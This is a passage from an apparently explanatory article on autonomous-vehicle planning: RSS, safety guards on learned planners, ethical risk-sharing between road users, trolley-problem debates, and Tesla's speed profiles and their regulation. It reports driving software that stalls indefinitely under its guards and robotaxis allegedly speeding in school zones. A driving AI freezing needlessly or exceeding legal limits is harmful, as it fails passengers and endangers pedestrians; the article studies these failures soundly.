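The RSS proof fails if the driver in front brakes harder than the formula assumes. Suppose the self-driving car keeps the 22-metre gap and brakes at 6 m/s² as planned, but the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the self-driving car hits it at 28 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also require the car to brake or swerve when another driver behaves improperly, provided it can do so without endangering anyone else. This helps only if the car has room to move. A car boxed in on a busy motorway can't prevent the vehicles around it from hitting it.

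RSS therefore guarantees that a car won't cause a crash, but the car can still be in one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the method, gives the example of another driver who cuts in recklessly and causes a collision, for which the RSS car is not responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a pedestrian waiting at a crossing with a red light. The car may pass at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the pedestrian is responsible. A court may well agree, but people do step out against red lights, and many more of them would survive if the car were going 30 km/h rather than 60. A car designed only to avoid blame need not slow down for them, so RSS works better as a minimum requirement than as a full description of careful driving.

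### Safety checks around learned planners

Engineers can't prove much about a large neural network, but they can check its output. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) placed a guard between a trained driving network and the controls of a simulated car. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. Each rule limits the throttle and brake or the steering. For obstacles, the guard uses an RSS-style stopping distance. For a red light, it calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line.

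If the network's command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't. Otherwise, the guard leaves the command unchanged. Because the guard acts last, it still enforces the limits when a speed command alters the network's behaviour.

The researchers tested the same network with and without the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same hazard, but one has objects and layouts like those in training and the other has unfamiliar ones.

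| | Familiar, without → with guard | Unfamiliar, without → with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% → 92.3% | 70.7% → 81.3% |
| Driving score (progress minus penalties) | 90.2 → 86.7 | 79.5 → 80.0 |

The guard helped most where the network was weakest. It stopped the car from driving into a wall painted to look like open road, because the radar detected something solid that the network had not recognised. With the guard, the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent, and the share with a collision with another vehicle fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72 to 92 per cent, and more drives ran out of time.

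The driving score barely changed on unfamiliar routes, since it penalises a stalled car as well as a crashed one. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. Otherwise, a team that wants a high score has little reason to add a guard like this one.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) directly compares penalties with hard limits. Its method adjusts the paths that a learned planner proposes, penalising closeness to other road users and rejecting any path on which the car's outline would overlap theirs. Over 220 simulated routes, it cut collisions from 117 to 97. The rate per kilometre fell more steeply, from 8.2 to 5.6, because the car also got further along its routes. Removing the overlap test on 36 of the routes while keeping the penalty raised collisions from 10 to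 17. The car covered almost exactly the same distance, so in this test the hard limit prevented crashes without reducing the car's progress. However, more than five collisions per kilometre is still a terrible record, and the limit is only as reliable as the planner's forecast of where other road users will be.

Some systems learn to estimate the risk as well. The planner in *SAFER* (2026) predicts the results of several plans, including which will end in a collision. In 315 moments it estimated that the plan from its original network was more likely than not to go wrong. In 98 per cent of these moments it switched to a plan that it predicted would be safe, but a collision still followed within three seconds in 8 per cent. The predictions are useful as warnings but far too inaccurate to enforce a risk cap of 5 in a million.

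### Cars that wait too long

A guard that can only slow the car down will sometimes stop it permanently, because it can't plan a safe path to replace the dangerous one it blocks. In one of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' tests, the network steered into the oncoming lane, no permitted command remained, and the car stayed stopped until time ran out.

Priority orderings can also keep a car from moving, because staying parked nearly always carries less risk of a collision than setting off. Rulebooks usually put progress at the bottom. Abouelazm and colleagues arranged their 2025 reward in similar levels but ranked progress higher, because they feared the car would learn never to move. Wongpiromsarn's thresholds are a better solution for a planner that ranks its goals, since they let the car set off once the risk is acceptably low.

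A car can also be in danger when it stands still. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) added simple checks to a learned planner that uses only cameras. The checks hold a stationary car until the vehicle ahead has moved away, stop it behind obstacles, and keep it on the road. In 3,625 five-second simulated scenes, the car was at fault in a collision or left the road in 90 scenes with the checks, compared with 103 without them. But the average score, which measures progress compared with a human driver, fell from 0.936 to 0.924 because the car often waited when the human had already left. In some scenes, the vehicle behind ran into the waiting car. The test exaggerates this danger because those vehicles replayed recorded drives and could not react, but drivers on real roads don't expect a car to stop for no visible reason either.

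Shu and colleagues solved much of this by letting the car creep forward. If a separate detector finds at least 8 metres of free road, the car may move up to 3.5 metres, so it never enters space the detector hasn't checked. Among 541 scenes that began with the car held, creeping improved the score in 232 and lowered it in none. It also halved the number of scenes in which the vehicle behind hit the car. The full system reduced the number of scenes with incidents from 103 to 45, and its average score of 0.957 was higher than the original planner's.

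Most of that safety gain came from retraining part of the planner to stay away from the edge of the road, not from the checks. At-fault collisions fell only from 11 to 7. The checks also use a map that leaves out cyclists, and they were tuned for one simulator. Even so, creeping shows that a frozen car doesn't always need a looser safety limit. It may just need an option the planner had not considered, such as moving forward slowly to get a better view.

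### Instructions as evidence

All these methods limit what a request for speed can do. It also helps if the car interprets the request as intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests how, although it deals with instructions from engineers. The robot treats its reward function as evidence of what its designers wanted. That evidence is reliable only for the situations they had in mind, so in a new situation the robot considers several goals that could explain the reward function and avoids actions that turn out badly under some of them.

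A car could treat "as fast as possible" the same way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible wish is proportional to how common that wish is times how likely someone with it is to use those words. The numbers here are again invented.

| What the passenger wants | Share of passengers | Chance of using these words | Probability after hearing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wasted time, but ordinary driving | 90% | 10% | 62.5% |
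| Hard braking and cornering too | 9% | 50% | 31% |
| Speed, whatever the danger | 1% | 90% | 6% |

Most people who say this still want an ordinary drive, because passengers who want one are so common to begin with. Suppose rough driving scores 2 points if the passenger would accept it and −3 if they wouldn't. It then scores about −1.1 on average, so the car should drive smoothly and look for a quicker route. Better still, it could ask whether the passenger minds a rougher ride, which a car that took the request literally would have no reason to do.

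The answer depends heavily on the first column, which engineers would have to estimate from real passengers. The car could also miss a good reason for an unusual request, such as a medical emergency, if it assumes the passenger is like everyone else.

Even a perfect guess about what the passenger wants would not make the car safe for others. If she belongs to the 1 per cent who want speed whatever the danger, a car that only serves her wishes will put a cyclist at risk. Treating instructions as evidence of what passengers want can spare them the drive in Tegmark's airport story, but protecting the cyclist also requires a limit that the passenger's wishes can't change.

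## Whose risk should count, and for how much?

A planner distributes risk among road users whenever it picks a speed or a position in the lane. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Keeping well away from the truck protects the passengers, who would be badly hurt in a collision with something so heavy, but brings the car closer to the cyclist. Moving closer to the truck protects the cyclist but leaves the passengers with more of the risk.

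Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, warns that crash totals can hide shifts in who bears the risk. Suppose self-driving cars cut a city's traffic injuries from 100 a year to 80. Injuries to car occupants fall from 70 to 40, but injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise from 30 to 40. The city could report a 20 per cent fall in injuries even though its streets have become more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists.

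### Five principles and one cyclist

Engineers and philosophers have proposed several principles for dividing risk:

- **Least total risk:** add up everyone's risk and choose the path with the lowest sum.
- **Priority to the worst-off:** make the largest risk that any one person bears as small as possible.
- **Equal treatment:** make people's risks as similar as possible.
- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of whoever created the danger.
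- **Maximum acceptable risk:** expose nobody to more than a set amount if there is any alternative.

These principles can conflict even in a simple case. In the table, the car is about to overtake the cyclist while the truck is alongside. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the truck driver, who is in little danger.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Largest | Difference |
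|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 2 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Pass in the middle | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Pass close to the truck | 11 | 9 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Slow down and stay behind | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the car passes, least total risk puts it close to the cyclist, priority to the worst-off puts it in the middle, and equal treatment puts it close to the truck. Under the responsibility principle, the car's position depends on who created the danger. If the cyclist is riding at night without lights and the planner counts his risk at half, the car passes close to him. If the planner instead halves the passenger's risk, because she brought a heavy, fast vehicle onto the road, the car passes in the middle. With a maximum acceptable risk of 8, the car has to stay behind the cyclist.

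Staying behind is also the best path under the other principles. The principles divide the danger of overtaking differently, but waiting is safer under all of them, and the car loses only time. As with the parked van earlier, a large enough weight on time can make the car overtake under any principle except maximum acceptable risk.

Least total risk counts everybody, but it puts no limit on how unequal the result may be. In the first row of the table, the cyclist bears six times the passenger's risk. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) says that in some situations this comes close to targeting one road user to save the others. Equal treatment can reduce the inequality but raise the total risk. Moving from the middle to the truck's side narrows the difference, but it adds 6 to the passenger's risk and takes only 1 off the cyclist's.

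According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm defend a version of the responsibility principle on which someone who recklessly causes a dangerous situation is more liable to bear the risk than someone who took proper care. This would also affect a passenger who asks the car to hurry. If her request creates the extra danger, the principle is a reason to discount her risk rather than that of a pedestrian she passes.

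### A planner that combines the principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built all five principles into one planner at the Technical University of Munich. It generates many possible paths and calculates, for each path and each road user,

risk = probability of a collision × harm

The probability comes from a neural network that forecasts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from US crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

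Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The first factor gives the lighter party most of the change. When a 1.5-tonne car hits a 15-tonne truck, the car undergoes 91 per cent of it. The planner uses separate harm curves for people inside vehicles and people outside them. It ignores age, sex and other personal traits, which some laws forbid a car to weigh.

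Next, the planner sets aside every path that exceeds the maximum acceptable risk. It scores the rest on risk, travel time and comfort, and picks the best. If no path passes, it chooses based on risk alone.

The other four principles determine the risk score:

risk score = w_B × average + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm − w_B × discount

The average is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. Worst harm is the greatest harm the path could do to anyone, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. The discount is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility, which runs from 0 to just below 1.

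The choice of weights can change which manoeuvre the car selects. In the overtaking example, suppose the score contains only the average risk, with a weight of 1, and inequality. If the weight on inequality is below 0.1, the car passes close to the cyclist. Between 0.1 and 0.83 it passes in the middle, and above 0.83 it passes close to the truck. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all principles equal weight in their tests. Equal weights here would make the car pass close to the truck, which is the passing manoeuvre with the highest total risk.

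Worst harm is difficult to balance against the other terms because it ignores probability. A harm might be 0.5, while a risk, which includes the small chance of a collision, might be 0.00001. Raising the harm to the power γ is supposed to correct for this, but it shrinks smaller harms far more than larger ones. With γ at 17, a harm of 0.5 becomes about 0.000008, while a harm of 0.9 only falls to about 0.17.

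Geisslinger and colleagues intended the planner never to gain by endangering someone at fault. But their printed formula averages risk over the number of road users without dividing the discount for responsibility by that number. Taken literally, with five road users and a pedestrian who is half responsible, the pedestrian's risk would count as 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the car would improve its score by endangering him. Dividing the discount by five as well fixes this, because his risk then counts as 0.1.

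### What the tests found

The Munich team ran its ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, without the responsibility principle. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so the team compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The standard planner was the worst for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists and increased the car's own risk by a smaller amount.

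These are the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to minimise. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and in them pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The results show that a planner can shift estimated risk away from vulnerable road users, but provide little evidence that doing so reduces those users' injuries.

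Geisslinger later tested the maximum acceptable risk in the same scenarios. The table shows the harm scores from all the crashes added together.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| None | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in a million | 12.73 |

A limit of 1 in 100,000 reduced total harm by 21 per cent. The stricter limit did slightly worse, probably because the other vehicles in the simulation follow fixed paths and will drive into a car that slows or stops. The limit barely slowed the car, which averaged about 31 km/h at both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. In these tests, who suffered the harm depended mainly on the weights in the risk score, and the limit had little effect on it.

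### Criticism of the planner

The philosophers Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to a later study by Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues, they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Geisslinger defends using several principles on the grounds that any single one gives an unacceptable answer in some situation. The overtaking example shows that following one principle would sometimes be unfair, but also that the weights decide the outcome when principles conflict. No ethical theory supplies those weights. Geisslinger and colleagues leave them to public agreement and suggest that they could vary between countries or even individuals. Individual settings would be hard to reconcile with the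 planner's purpose, because a passenger could choose weights that favour herself.

The car's sensors also detect only part of the traffic. Suppose a driver swerves towards the car to avoid a third vehicle that the sensors miss. The planner could treat the driver as responsible and give his risk less weight, even though he reacted correctly. Geisslinger and colleagues concede a similar problem with pedestrians, since someone who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing danger. They still want to count responsibility, partly to discourage people who know that self-driving cars will stop from stepping in front of them.

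Limited information also makes equality hard to measure. If the car passes three cyclists, the planner considers three possible collisions for the car but only one for each cyclist. If it compared their total risks, the car would appear to be in the most danger, and the planner would shift risk onto the cyclists to equalize the totals. Geisslinger avoids this by comparing the risks to the two parties in each possible collision separately.

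This work did not include tests of the planner in a real vehicle, but other researchers have reused its ideas. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* trains a simulated car with cost terms for average risk, equality and worst harm, and compares it with a selfish version.

### Risk as other drivers see it

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's point of view alone. The people around a self-driving car don't know what it is about to do. In the paper's example, a car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car may have measured the gap precisely and calculated a low risk, but the manoeuvre still surprises the other driver.

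Their own planner makes two estimates for each other road user. One is the expected severity of a collision for the car, given its uncertainty about what the other will do. The other is the expected severity for the other road user, given how uncertain that person probably is about the car. The planner then balances risk against keeping to its intended path and speed, in one of three modes:

- **Egoistic:** count only the car's risk.
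- **Altruistic:** count only the other road users' risk.
- **Collective:** count the average of the two.

The researchers used 683 simulated scenarios, made up of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 recorded highway scenes. They ran each scenario seven times, once in egoistic mode and three times in each of the other two modes, once each with low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car.

Compared with egoistic mode, collective mode cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Risk cost is the planner's total of estimated risk, with a discount that depends on how far ahead the planner is looking, so these percentages don't measure changes in crashes or injuries. Altruistic mode had the worst overall result. It put the car in much more danger and often reduced the risk to others little more than collective mode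 did.

Considering other people hardly slowed the car. In collective mode it covered between 1.2 per cent less and 1.7 per cent more distance than in egoistic mode, depending on the type of scenario and the level of uncertainty. It drove more assertively when others could predict its movements. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when their uncertainty about its movements was low, but slowed to take a larger gap behind the next vehicle when their uncertainty was moderate or high. In altruistic mode the car could be much slower, covering 11 per cent less distance at T-junctions when uncertainty was high.

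These results rest on several assumptions. The other vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. Hardly any models exist of how other drivers predict what a self-driving car will do, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scene. They also assumed that other drivers correctly guess the car's plan on average and are unsure only of the details. They simplified how severity differs between the two sides, so the study mostly tests differences in uncertainty and is less informative about the much greater harm a cyclist suffers in a collision with a car.

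The most important of these limitations is that nobody in the simulation can react to the car. Predictable driving makes people safer largely because they can respond in time, for example by braking when they see that the car is about to pull out, so the study may understate this benefit. Giving way or waiting is also more dangerous when other vehicles can't brake, which may partly explain why altruistic mode did so badly.

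### What people want from their own car

Even if cars can protect others without giving up much, buyers may not want them to. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied what people think a car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. According to Nyholm, people thought other people's cars should minimise total harm, even if that meant harming the person inside, but they wanted their own cars always to save the person inside.

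This gives manufacturers a reason to sell cars that favour their owners. At the Paris motor show in 2016, a Mercedes representative said the company's self-driving cars would always prioritise their owners. Klampfer (2022), in *Ethical and Political Dilemmas of Programming Autonomous Vehicles*, treats the conflict as a coordination problem. Each buyer would like everyone else to have a car that minimises total harm, but is tempted to choose a more protective one. Klampfer argues that society can solve the problem if it is willing to limit consumer choice. If every car had to follow the same rule, nobody could buy extra protection that puts other people at greater risk. But some people might refuse to use such cars, and if the cars were safer than human drivers, that refusal would also lead to deaths.

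The surveys asked about certain death, but a real car's choices usually change small probabilities of harm. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a survey by Krügel and Uhl about choices of this second kind, in which participants decided how much room a self-driving car should leave on each side. They put the car in the middle when the vehicles to its left and right had equal numbers of occupants, and closer to the vehicle with fewer people when the numbers differed. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that people accept some risk themselves for the benefit of others.

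This suggests that the conflict is milder in everyday driving, although it does not replicate the 2016 surveys because it asked a different question. The simulations also suggest this, since the passenger in collective mode accepts an increase of about 8 per cent in a small risk, a far smaller sacrifice than her life. What people choose in a survey may still differ from what they would buy.

Geisslinger tried to remove self-interest from the answers. He followed the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair rules are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. In an online survey, 247 participants chose between pairs of risk distributions without knowing which person they would be. On average, they gave the most weight to minimising total risk and little to equality. They were divided over whether to prioritise minimising total risk or minimising the severity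 of the possible harm.

The participants were not representative of the public, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of their answers is a compromise that few of them may support. They also gave equality a low weight, but in his simulations the equality principle seemed to do the most to protect pedestrians and cyclists, so a planner that followed the survey closely could lose some of that protection.

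The format of a survey can also affect its answers. The Moral Machine, a later project by Bonnefon and colleagues, asked millions of people around the world to choose whom a car should kill, for example three grandfathers or four toddlers. The answers differed between countries. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that many people reject such choices when they are also given the option of treating everyone equally. But equal treatment could mean choosing at random, counting every life once, or giving everyone the same risk, and each would require different software.

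### Do trolley problems help?

Many of these surveys use versions of the trolley problem, and philosophers disagree about whether such cases are useful to engineers. According to *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars*, the dominant view in the debate is that self-driving cars will face dilemmas of this kind. Geoff Keeling wrote one of the main defences of the comparison, and his argument doesn't depend on such dilemmas being likely. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that doesn't exist but helps people understand real ones. A trolley case removes uncertainty and blame so that people can see what they think about one question, such as whether the number of people harmed matters.

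The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White argue that early work on the trolley problem offers useful ways to distinguish people who are involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, relies on a similar distinction. In remarks quoted in Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, he asks why a car should avoid a cyclist who runs a red light by swerving into another car that is obeying the law. A planner that only minimised total harm would swerve whenever hitting the other car was likely to be less severe than hitting the cyclist.

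Critics reply that such cases rarely arise on the road. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to avoid a crash has no time to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall argues that for a car in working order, braking hard is always safer than swerving. Hölzer also wants braking to be the default, partly because philosophers have never agreed on why it should be permissible to redirect danger towards someone else. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, once defended such redirection but later rejected it.

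Braking is a sensible default, but the claims by Himmelreich and Davnall are too strong. In the rulebook test by Censi and colleagues, the planner had time to choose between two collisions, and swerving led to the slower one. This situation may be rare, but the software still has to do something when it occurs.

Noah Goodall shares Roff's objection that trolley cases leave out uncertainty, and so do Nyholm and his co-author Jilles Smids, who add that a car's designers also have to consider who is responsible for the danger. Roff also argues that engineers can't train a car to make the right choice in a dilemma until someone has decided what the right choice is. Surveys don't settle that, because they show what people think, which may not be what morality requires. As a partial answer, the Moral Machine's researchers argue that even a correct ethical theory would be useless if the public rejected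 it and refused to use the cars.

The critics are most persuasive about speed. In the earlier braking example, the computer-driven car can stop for the pedestrian at 45 km/h, but at 50 km/h it hits him unless it swerves, perhaps towards someone else. The car faces this dilemma only because of the speed it chose several seconds earlier, when it had much better options. A survey that starts when the crash is already unavoidable leaves out that choice.

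Streetsblog USA makes the same complaint about road design. If a protected lane separates cyclists from traffic, a car never has to choose between hitting a cyclist and hitting someone else. The article also recommends speed limiters and emergency braking. This is a good argument for changing roads and vehicles, but a car's designers still have to decide how it behaves on today's roads.

In 1996 Kamm proposed a thought experiment that is as clear as a trolley case and also involves speed. The designers of a self-driving ambulance must choose its program in advance. They can program it always to prioritize getting dying patients to hospital quickly, even if it will sometimes hit pedestrians, or never to prioritize speed in this way. Kamm has since said that the case differs in important ways from the ethics of real self-driving cars. But the ambulance's designers face much the same decision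 as those of an ordinary self-driving car, because both must set a policy for many trips before they know who will be in the road. A dying patient's need is also far more urgent than that of someone late for a flight, so if the faster program is hard to justify for the ambulance, it is even harder to justify for a trip to the airport.

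## Who may tell the car to go faster?

Designers fix most of a car's behaviour before a trip begins and decide who can change its speed during it. The person who asks the car to go faster isn't always held responsible for the result.

| Who | What they can change | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Speed setting, pedals, steering | Tickets, and criminal charges after a crash |
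| Robotaxi passenger | Only what the company's app or screen offers | Not the driving |
| Fleet operator | Where and when the cars run, and what passengers may request | How its service behaves |
| Manufacturer | Which settings exist and what each one does | Safety defects |

Tesla both manufactures and operates its robotaxis. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), so a passenger who wants to go faster can only ask.

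### Tesla's speed profiles

The best-known speed commands are in Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five profiles that determine how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes to gain speed.

| Profile | Description in the manual |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
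| Chill | Keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more lane changes |

The default profile is Sloth, and the car keeps the driver's last choice. The car sets its speed using the profile, the posted limit, the speed of nearby vehicles, navigation data and past data from other Teslas. The manual gives no maximum speed for any profile, and only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit. In a newer manual, Tesla changed "under" to "at or below" in that description.

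Drivers used to have more control. An older Tesla manual describes a Max Speed Offset setting, the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected limit when it needed to match traffic. Drivers could also adjust the maximum speed with a scroll wheel. The manual explains that the maximum limited how fast the car went, while the profile determined how urgently it drove. In a planner's terms, the maximum was a constraint and the profile was something like a weight, so the driver could ask for more urgency without raising the maximum speed.

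Tesla merged the two controls in October 2025. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of the release notes, says that a more assertive profile now raises the maximum speed, and that the scroll wheel selects a profile instead of an exact offset. Owners have found a partial workaround, a general speed cap that still limits the system. But they can set it only while parked and no lower than 50 mph (80 km/h), so it doesn't help on city streets.

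Tesla does not plan to restore the old control. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that "max speed control is an anti pattern" and that the company was working on learning users' "implied preferences", according to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. His position has some merit, because a margin that suits an empty motorway may be far too high beside a school. But a cap is compatible with learning preferences, since the software can still choose any lower speed.

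Learning from drivers' behaviour is also imbalanced, because drivers can ask for a little more speed more easily than a little less. A driver can press the accelerator while the system keeps running, but touching the brake switches it off. To slow down slightly without taking over, she has to choose a slower profile, which also changes the car's lane behaviour. Even if the software learns her preferences well, they don't show what people outside the car would accept.

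### How US regulators responded

Tesla had offered driving profiles that broke traffic law before. InsideEVs reports that two of the three profiles in an early version of FSD, Average and Assertive, allowed the car to roll through stop signs. Tesla removed that behaviour through a recall in early 2022, after NHTSA raised concerns. The recall is a useful precedent because the regulator held Tesla responsible for the car's behaviour even though the driver had chosen the profile.

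NHTSA has so far been milder about speed. When drivers reported in October 2025 that Tesla's Mad Max mode exceeded posted limits, the agency said that it was asking Tesla for more information and that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Reuters, *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, 2025).

That month, NHTSA (2025) opened a formal investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas and a broader set of traffic violations. It began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. The agency can consider other violations, but the information request that NHTSA (2025) sent Tesla in December doesn't list speeding among them and contains no questions about the profiles.

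NHTSA's central question in the investigation may explain the omission: whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no time to intervene. A driver who selects Mad Max can hardly be surprised when the car speeds, and usually has plenty of time to slow it down. But that reasoning considers only the driver, and does not protect a pedestrian who never chose the profile.

### Drivers who got the ticket

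Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone (103 km/h in a 72 zone) in the summer of 2026. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* takes its title from the driver's defence. The police replied that driver assistance does not replace the driver. Electrek's *Watch Tesla driver plea with police after FSD drove 64 mph* agrees that the driver was legally responsible, but blames Tesla for removing the control that could have prevented the offence.

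Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, had received a ticket of his own in Quebec. He writes in *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* that the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone less than two minutes after he switched FSD on. He says he was using the Standard profile and his foot was off the accelerator. His video supports his claim about the accelerator, but Tesla's recording doesn't show the profile. With the old control, he would have set a margin of 15 km/h, and the car would have stopped accelerating at about 65 km/h.

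Lambert accepts that he was responsible and paid the fine, but he argues that a driver who is responsible for the car's speed should be able to set it. He did have some control, because a supervising driver can always brake, but he had to notice the excess speed and react. A cap would have prevented it. If his account is right, a driver can break the limit by a wide margin without choosing one of the fast profiles, though two tickets are too few to establish how often this happens.

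### A percentage above the limit in Europe

According to Claims Journal (2026), Tesla offers European drivers "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset", which lets the car exceed the limit, instead of the American profiles. In Australia, The Driven lists the profiles as Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, without Mad Max. A driver's options therefore depend first on what the manufacturer offers in that country and what regulators let it offer.

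Sweden's Transport Administration asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla disabled the offset, according to newmobility.news' *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, went further in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), calling on governments to reject two of the system's speed functions. Officials in Estonia and Denmark, which had already allowed FSD, pointed out that the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit.

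Tesla has made a partial concession. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a lower maximum margin in November at Tesla's request. RDW also announced a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. EU governments may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the old margin permitted 75 km/h and the new one permits 55. In the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the van, the computer-driven car hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h if it was doing 50, at 34 km/h if it was doing 55, and at 63 km/h if it was doing 75. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of death at 63 km/h is about one in three. The 10 per cent margin is much safer than the old one, but driving at 55 instead of 50 still roughly doubles the pedestrian's risk of a serious or fatal injury.

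A margin above the limit also depends on the car reading the limit correctly. The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested FSD around Brussels before Tesla reduced the margin. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that the car averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones tested. It displayed the wrong limit in 90 per cent of the zones, sometimes moments after correctly identifying a 30 sign. A car that reads the limit as 50 km/h can drive at 55 in a 30 zone and still stay within a 10 per cent margin. Johanna.be also found that the car often yielded courteously to cyclists, but the supervising driver had to stop it from trying to overtake them on streets where Belgian law forbids it.

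### Robotaxis near schools

Regulators and Tesla have so far held the supervising driver responsible, but a driverless car has no such driver. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones while their automated driving system is on. NHTSA (2026) opened a record on 9 October covering an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs from the 2026 model year. The evidence is three video links, and the record lists no crashes, injuries or deaths.

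The claim remains an allegation. NHTSA is deciding whether to grant the petition, which would lead to a full investigation. Claims Journal reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

If the allegation is true, the software might be missing the sign, failing to recognise the hours when the lower limit applies, or following other drivers who are speeding. The first two would be errors of perception, while the third would mean that the car's objective gives too much weight to keeping up with traffic. The company would be responsible in all three cases, because no passenger set the speed. The fleet is so small that the absence of crashes is weak reassurance. Children run into the road near schools, as one did in front of a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica in January 2026, and a few km/h can determine how badly a child is hurt.

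### When the driver floors the accelerator

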